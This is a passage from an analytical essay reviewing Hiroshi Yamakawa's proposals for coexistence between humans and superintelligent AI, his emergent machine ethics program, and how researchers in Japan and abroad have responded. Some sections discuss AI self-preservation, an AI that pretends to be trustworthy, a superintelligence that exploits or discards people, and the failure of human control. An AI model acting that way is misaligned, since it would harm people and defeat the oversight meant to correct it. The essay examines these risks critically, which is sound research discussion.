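When someone at the July talk asked this question, Yamakawa answered that AIs could learn from the robustness and redundancy that biological societies have built up over long periods. The idea has some merit because living populations are varied. A disease that kills some individuals usually spares others, whereas a single software flaw could disable every copy of an AI at once.

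This answer seems to conflict with Yamakawa's other work. In *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies*, Yamakawa (2024) argues that a digital society could be more peaceful and sustainable than a biological one. Its members could share designs widely, store information cheaply and lie dormant until needed, and they wouldn't have to resemble their parents. The two claims are compatible if biology is good at surviving shocks and bad at keeping the peace. But he also says that digital societies could be designed to have much of the variety found in biology.

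A superintelligence could also learn about robustness without keeping people around, by studying records of human societies, or forests and bacteria, which have been robust for much longer. People might be more valuable as a backup. An electromagnetic pulse that destroyed computer chips would leave most people alive, and they could rebuild the machines. But a fairly small number of skilled people could do that, and they would matter less once the AI had well-protected hardware in enough places.

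A sympathetic reader of the manifesto commented that Yamakawa accepts that people could offer only limited value to an all-powerful superintelligence. PSS reflects the same concern, since its agenda includes finding out when people would become unnecessary. If the bargain can't last, people's long-term safety depends on the AIs' ethics.

### Emergent machine ethics

In Yamakawa's plan, emergent machine ethics (EME) is meant to supply those ethics. The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter (2026) announced that it had started work within ALIGN on 1 January, with Yamakawa as chair, and invited researchers working on EME and AI immune systems to join. Later that month, Yamakawa, Slavkovik and Rzepka (2026) brought EME together with formal methods, which use mathematics to verify how a system behaves, at a workshop in Singapore.

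By December 2025 the research program had three pillars. "Ethics emergence dynamics" studies how norms form when AIs and people interact, using game theory and simulations in which many agents learn at once. The "inter-intelligence evaluation system" would let AIs and people judge one another's conduct and help AIs refuse destructive requests, such as writing malicious software. "Human co-creation groundwork" covers what people teach AI at the start. It uses familiar alignment methods, such as learning from human examples, but people would also explain the reasons for their values and expect the AI's ethics to develop further. Later, AIs would point out inconsistencies in human ethics too.

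The first pillar is a search for conditions under which cooperative ethics would be an evolutionarily stable strategy. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, the few agents who try another strategy do worse, so that other strategy doesn't spread. In a simple example, agents meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. The table gives the payoff to the agent whose choice is on the left.

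| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 2 | 1 |

Let x be the share of agents who cooperate. A cooperator earns 3x on average, and a defector earns 2x + (1 − x) = 1 + x. Cooperators earn more when 3x > 1 + x, or when more than half the population cooperates. If 60% cooperate, they earn 1.8 on average against 1.6 for defectors, and cooperation spreads. If only 40% cooperate, they earn 1.2 against 1.4, and cooperation dies out. Universal cooperation and universal defection are both stable, and which one the population reaches depends on the share of cooperators at the start.

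This is a good argument for laying the groundwork early. It also shows how the immune system could help. If a penalty cut the payoff for exploiting a cooperator from 2 to 1, cooperation would spread from any share above a third. If the payoff were 4, defectors would always do better, and cooperation would die out whatever its starting share. Yamakawa's program doesn't derive any such condition for real AIs. It leaves the mathematics of convergence to future work and describes a good outcome as a hope.

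The game also treats every player as equally strong, but people would be weaker than the AI. Suppose an AI gains 0.1 by cooperating with a person and 1 by taking the person's resources, and the person can't retaliate. The AI gains more by taking the resources, however many people cooperate. Humans, for example, cooperate with one another on a huge scale, and some of that cooperation goes into farming chickens.

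In *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, Inoue is more optimistic about an "ecosystem" of interdependent AIs, people and companies. Its members would have a reason to keep the network stable, although short-term opportunism or a chain of failures could wreck it. This interdependence would protect people only while the AIs depended on them. After that, people would need other AIs to punish any AI that exploited humans, and those AIs would do so only if their ethics already covered beings who had nothing to offer in return.

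## How have other researchers responded?

Several researchers have joined the discussion Yamakawa started, though they do not accept his premises. Much of this discussion takes place at events he organizes, and he or his colleagues wrote most of the accounts of those events.

### The panel of August 2025

SIG-AGI made emergent machine ethics the special theme of its 30th meeting, which included an hour-long panel at Hokkaido University on 1 August 2025. Yamakawa moderated the panel and wrote SIG-AGI's report on it from audio recordings. Two of the three panelists, Taichiro Endo and Rafal Rzepka, had co-written a paper with him for the same meeting, *Toward Emergent Machine Ethics* (Yamakawa, Ichise and colleagues, 2025). The third, Naoto Iwahashi of Okayama Prefectural University, disagreed with Yamakawa about how soon AI might become dangerous and who should design its motives.

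Iwahashi regarded AI as a tool rather than an autonomous agent, and thought it unlikely to seriously threaten humanity for at least a few decades. Language models had improved more slowly than expected, and general-purpose robots didn't exist. Iwahashi wanted to use AI to extend human abilities, for example by helping elderly drivers avoid accidents. Yamakawa replied that the technical barriers might well be overcome, but that they gave people time to prepare in the meantime.

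AI has since progressed much faster than Iwahashi expected. Endo had told the panel that AI did well in mathematics olympiads but that even the big companies' agents were unreliable at simple operations. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how one engineer supervising an AI moved about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days. That doesn't show that AI endangers humanity, so Iwahashi's forecast could still be right, but slow progress was one of the main grounds for it. The example also counts against Yamakawa's reply, because he hoped that the unreliability of agents, among other barriers, would give people more time, and agents had become much more reliable within a year.

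Iwahashi argued that people should give AI the aim of preventing human catastrophe, since an AI that creates its own motives is very risky. Yamakawa answered that such a motive might arise naturally through instrumental convergence. This doesn't seem to address Iwahashi's concern, because an AI that wants to survive has a reason to avoid catastrophes that would destroy it, but Iwahashi was talking about catastrophes that would destroy people.

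Endo, of Tokyo Gakugei University, tries to improve AI's values by borrowing from developmental psychology, which describes stages of moral reasoning in adults. One standard test is the story of a man who steals a medicine he can't afford to save his dying wife. Endo has language models reflect on such dilemmas, and hopes to move them to a stage that values diversity and wholeness. By August 2025 the models had advanced but had not reached that stage.

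Yamakawa pointed out that if the wife were an AI, someone could pause her and restart her later, so a human dilemma may not apply to AIs. A simpler problem is that the story is famous, so a model that has read many discussions of it could give a mature answer without behaving any better. Yamakawa hoped that even a single dominant AI would protect people if it valued diversity. But such an AI could satisfy that value by preserving only a few thousand people.

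Endo also asked why an AI that wanted to preserve itself would build a better AI that might eliminate it. Yamakawa thought it would proceed gradually, testing the new version in a closed environment and restricting its authority. He also expected that only about 10 to 100 AIs would make final decisions, because a larger number would be more likely to run out of control. He doesn't expect testing and restriction to work when people use them, but they may work for AIs because each successor would be only slightly more capable than the AI controlling it.

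### How much of SIG-AGI's work is about safety?

The table covers five meetings. It counts a paper if its main subject, judging by the title and any abstract, is AI safety (including alignment and loss of control), AI rights, or coexistence between people and AI.

| Meeting | Papers | On safety, rights or coexistence |
|---|---|---|
| 24th, August 2023 | 7 | 2 |
| 26th, March 2024 | 11 | 3 |
| 29th, March 2025 | 7 | 3 |
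| 31st, December 2025 | 10 | 4 |
| 32nd, March 2026 | 7 | 2 |

The total is 14 of 42 papers, or a third. Including three doubtful cases would raise it to 17: Yamakawa's study of how an AI might survive without people, a study of how people and AI misinterpret AI's output, and a test in JSAI's *The 26th SIG-AGI* (2024) of whether Japanese language models are biased against animals. The table leaves out the 30th meeting, which had a special theme, so the share across all meetings could be higher.

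Yamakawa and Yoshinori Okamoto wrote or co-wrote nine of the 14 papers. The group gives Yamakawa a regular place to present his ideas, but most of the other papers at its meetings are ordinary technical research, on subjects such as artificial neural networks and sentence parsing.

### AI rights and the possibility of error

Okamoto, who works at a law and patent firm, co-wrote the paper that proposed Post-Singularity Symbiosis, so he is Yamakawa's ally rather than an outside critic. In a comment on *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, he calls AI rights an important element of living with superintelligence. His focus on what people owe to AI differs from Yamakawa's, which is mostly on how people can survive.

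In a 2023 paper listed by JSAI, Okamoto describes an AGI as a model of the world, an engine that solves problems, and a function that evaluates outcomes. He proposes that it should have the right to stop evaluating, to stop solving problems, and to remain in a state where it doesn't distinguish itself from other things. These rights might make AI safer as well as better off, because an AI that had stopped evaluating outcomes would have no reason to resist being switched off. However, a right to stop is useful only to an AI that wants to stop. A robot designed to fetch coffee, for example, would never use it, because stopping would prevent it from fetching the coffee.

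Okamoto's later work focuses more on law. In a paper of March 2025, also listed by JSAI, he considers whether an AGI should be a legal person and says that AI rights are primarily for the AI's own benefit. In December he proposed certifying AGIs that follow social norms and are themselves in a sound state. Certified AIs would have the right to prevent illegal acts by uncertified ones. This resembles Yamakawa's AI immune system, with the advantage that the enforcing AIs have been checked. But whoever issues the certificates must be able to tell a trustworthy AI from one that is pretending, and Yamakawa doubts that people could do this with a superintelligence. Okamoto returned to certification at the meeting of March 2026, according to SIG-AGI's programme.

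Masaharu Mizumoto, a philosopher at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, commented from the audience at the August panel. Mizumoto had just come from an international conference and was struck by how few of its topics concerned superintelligence. In a paper that JSAI lists for December 2025, Mizumoto argues that what AI most lacks is normativity, which people often mistake for following rules. Mizumoto defines it as the possibility of error.

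Mizumoto expects "practical knowledge" to become essential to alignment. This is the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's term for the knowledge people have of what they are intentionally doing. Mizumoto connects it with mistakes in acting, such as pressing the accelerator when you mean to press the brake. Changing a belief wouldn't correct that kind of mistake, as it would for someone who believes it is raining on a dry day.

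If Mizumoto is right, emergent machine ethics needs more than stable cooperation. A population of AIs might settle into cooperation without following a norm, much as water settles at the lowest point. To call the result ethics, a researcher would have to show that an AI would be making a mistake by its own standards if it stopped cooperating, and not merely changing its behavior.

### Who signed the manifesto?

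*The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* had nine named signatories by 10 June 2025, three days before its official launch. Six were Japanese: the information theorist Shunichi Amari, the AI researchers Hitoshi Matsubara and Tadahiro Taniguchi, the philosopher Shigeru Taguchi, a manga artist and a science fiction writer. The other three were Roman Yampolskiy, Mark S. Miller of the software company Agoric, and Evan Miyazono of Atlas Computing. All three had given keynote talks that March at a workshop Yamakawa co-chaired.

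An opinion columnist wrote later that month that the manifesto had "dozens" of signatories. The column ran in The Japan Times as *Make robots your colleague* (2025) and on NDTV as *Make the Robot Your Colleague, Not Overlord*. The columnist greeted the manifesto with "Well, kumbaya" and expected most people to ignore it, partly because nobody wants to fall behind in developing AI. The columnist also complained that talk of distant catastrophes distracts from present harms such as lost jobs, but called the proposal timely and saw some merit in treating machines as colleagues.

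Signing the manifesto doesn't commit anyone to Yamakawa's reasoning. Matsubara said he agreed to sign "almost reflexively" because he grew up with Astro Boy and made it a personal goal to build him. At the July 2025 dialogue, he argued that an AI can be a tool and a partner at the same time, according to the report by Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's staff.

Matsubara's example was shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. People looked down on shogi programs when they were weak, and sent threats to researchers when the programs began to challenge human players. Now that the programs are far stronger than any human, professionals train with them, and the champion Sota Fujii has brought the game unprecedented attention. This is good evidence that people can still enjoy and value a skill after machines surpass them at it. It is little evidence about life with a superintelligence, because people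 have kept control in the partnership Matsubara describes. A shogi program has no goals outside the game, and its owner can switch it off.

The same dialogue discussed why more people hadn't signed, and named four barriers:

- People who expect AI to overtake humanity very quickly find symbiosis unrealistic and fear domination.
- In Western Christian cultures, a belief that humans rule the world makes equality with AI hard to accept.
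- Employees of AI companies can't easily endorse symbiosis when their employers describe AI as a tool.
- People instinctively fear a being more intelligent than themselves.

Only the first of these is an objection to the proposal. The others attribute hesitation to culture, jobs or instincts, which makes it easy to overlook people who have considered the idea and think it mistaken.

Yamakawa's *Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue* lists three more dialogues in 2025: the second in July, on the AI immune system; the third in August, on emergent machine ethics; and the fourth in December. According to Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, Yusuke Hayashi proposed "cognitive warfare against AI" at the second dialogue. If people could no longer shut down a group of AIs, they might still influence its beliefs, much as campaigners try to influence voters. Hayashi is one of Yamakawa's closest collaborators,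 but his proposal sounds more like control than symbiosis, and AIs that noticed it might trust people less.

These activities now have a permanent organization, the chapter that ALIGN founded in January 2026. It has 13 councilors besides Yamakawa, from fields that include legal philosophy, neuroscience and wearable computing. In *Greetings on the Establishment of "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter"*, Yamakawa (2026) thanks many supporters without giving a number, and leaves the chapter's mission to be worked out later.

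### Is Japan passive about existential risk?

Yamakawa has tried to explain why people in Japan take little part in discussions of existential risk, the risk that AI will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. He blames the expectation that AI will be friendly and *sontaku*, the habit of guessing what one's superiors want and not contradicting it. He also thinks Japanese people prefer concrete situations to abstract argument, and that the country's "agile" governance, which stresses flexible responses, is slow to deal with long-term dangers. He lists some less cultural reasons too, including that people don't realize how feasible AGI is, that the debate is mostly in English, and that other countries expect little of Japan.

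Some evidence suggests that Japanese people are relaxed about AI. The newspaper column cites an Ipsos survey in which only 25% of Japanese respondents said that products using AI made them nervous, the lowest share of any country, compared with 64% of Americans. In *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka*, an interview by the Washington think tank CSIS, Habuka also describes a robot-friendly culture that may have roots in animism. But the survey question was about products rather than extinction, and the answers can't show whether religion or cartoons are responsible. Habuka also gives a more practical reason for welcoming AI, that Japan has an aging population and too few workers.

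The claim that abstract arguments don't catch on in Japan is weaker. Yamakawa posted his list in reply to Kadoi's *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan*, a question on the LessWrong forum. In the same thread, a lawyer who had lived in Tokyo for twelve years agreed with the claim but added that perhaps it is true of most of the world, in which case it can't explain why Japan is different. The lawyer also considered agile governance wiser than the European Union's approach. Another commenter expected practical arguments about safety to do well because Japan is famously averse to risk. National character is a weak explanation if it can account for both indifference to danger and fear of it.

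Two members of the group AI Safety Tokyo question the importance of language. Commenting on *The best AI safety introductions for Japanese speakers*, one notes that web browsers already translate English pages. The other says Japan lacks an explanation of why British and American views on AI are relevant there.

Koskinen puts more weight on money in *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*. Koskinen, a volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, reports about 80 events on AI safety in Japan in the past year, so people already in the field don't lack interest. But of the 20 to 25 grant applications that Koskinen's close contacts submitted in 2026, only tiny ones for venue fees succeeded. About a dozen people Koskinen knows came to Japan, worked on AI safety for six months and then left the field because they couldn't get funding. Koskinen is trying to raise $2.1 million, which is a reason to treat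 this account with caution. Koskinen also agrees with Yamakawa that politicians and the public know little about existential risk.

In *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*, an engineer in Tokyo replies that money will achieve nothing until the country has a strategy. But the engineer thinks the public is interested, noting that a major newspaper put an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face on its front page the day after it happened.

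Japan has also become less passive about AI safety. In 2023, *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem*, by the organizers of a conference in Tokyo, reported that alignment had received very little attention in Japan. The government opened an AI Safety Institute in February 2024, and by Koskinen's figures its funding rose from about $2.4 million in one year's supplementary budget to $56 million in the next. Koskinen adds that the institute gives no grants and has published no evaluations of the most advanced models. Still, Japan's religious traditions didn't change in those two years, so they can't have been much of an obstacle to spending on AI safety.

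### Reception abroad

Yamakawa has reached foreign specialists mainly through the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), where he helped organize workshops in 2025 and 2026. His call for papers, *PSS 2025* (2024), argued that the smaller humanity's chance of survival, the more crucial the work would be, since raising the chance from 1% to 10% would multiply it by ten. But raising it from 50% to 59% would be worth just as much, because both increases add nine percentage points.

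The first workshop took place in Philadelphia on 3 March 2025. Ryota Takatsuki, one of Yamakawa's co-chairs, wrote the account of it in Alon, Annunziata and colleagues' *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2025 AAAI Conference*. The workshop accepted 12 papers, on subjects from consciousness to AI rights, and gave its best paper award to Endo.

The keynote speakers disagreed about what to do. Yampolskiy was as pessimistic about controlling AI as in his earlier work. Miller wanted decentralized systems instead of central control, and some form of universal capital to support people whose skills had lost their economic value. Miyazono argued that safety based on rules works better than safety based on values, and proposed writing formal safety requirements and automatically checking that an AI meets them. This is nearly the opposite of relying on an AI to develop good values, yet Miyazono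 signed the manifesto three months later.

The second workshop, in Singapore on 27 January 2026, involved more of the established researchers in machine ethics. Specialists from Bergen and Manchester helped edit its proceedings, *Machine Ethics* (Slavkovik, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2026). *Preface for The Machine Ethics Workshop*, by Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues, reports that reviewers accepted 11 of 23 submissions, which is a stricter test than SIG-AGI appears to apply. It also credits SIG-AGI with developing the foundations of emergent machine ethics, but three of SIG-AGI's current or former officers helped write the preface.

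The organizers' *Report on the First International Workshop on Emergent Machine Ethics* presents emergent ethics as a complement to formal methods, so the specialists could take part without believing that human control will fail. One of the two invited speakers, Mizuki Oka of the Artificial Life Institute, took a position close to Yamakawa's and recommended moving from hierarchical control to an ecosystem in which people and AI create shared meanings.

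The other, Elizaveta Tennant, was more skeptical about leaving ethics to learning. In *Between Rules and Reasoning*, Tennant (2026) asks whether learning is enough or teaches AI to mimic moral behavior without understanding what is at stake. According to the preface, Tennant's answer is to combine learning with formal methods that people can verify. The same doubt applies to emergent ethics, since AIs that learned to cooperate with one another might also be mimicking moral behavior.

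One LessWrong reader made the most direct challenge, objecting that equal coexistence would require solving alignment or control first. Another defended Yamakawa, saying the manifesto might help find alternatives to futures with suffering on a vast scale if a superintelligence is only partly aligned. This suggestion is useful because partial alignment seems at least as likely as complete success or failure.

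The defender's claim that the manifesto doesn't imply equality was less convincing. The sentence that people sign doesn't mention equality, but Yamakawa calls for "equal coexistence with AI" in his announcement, and *Emergent Machine Ethics* (Yamakawa and Endo, 2025) describes the aim as an egalitarian relationship. The critic had read Yamakawa correctly, though someone who agreed with the critic could still sign.
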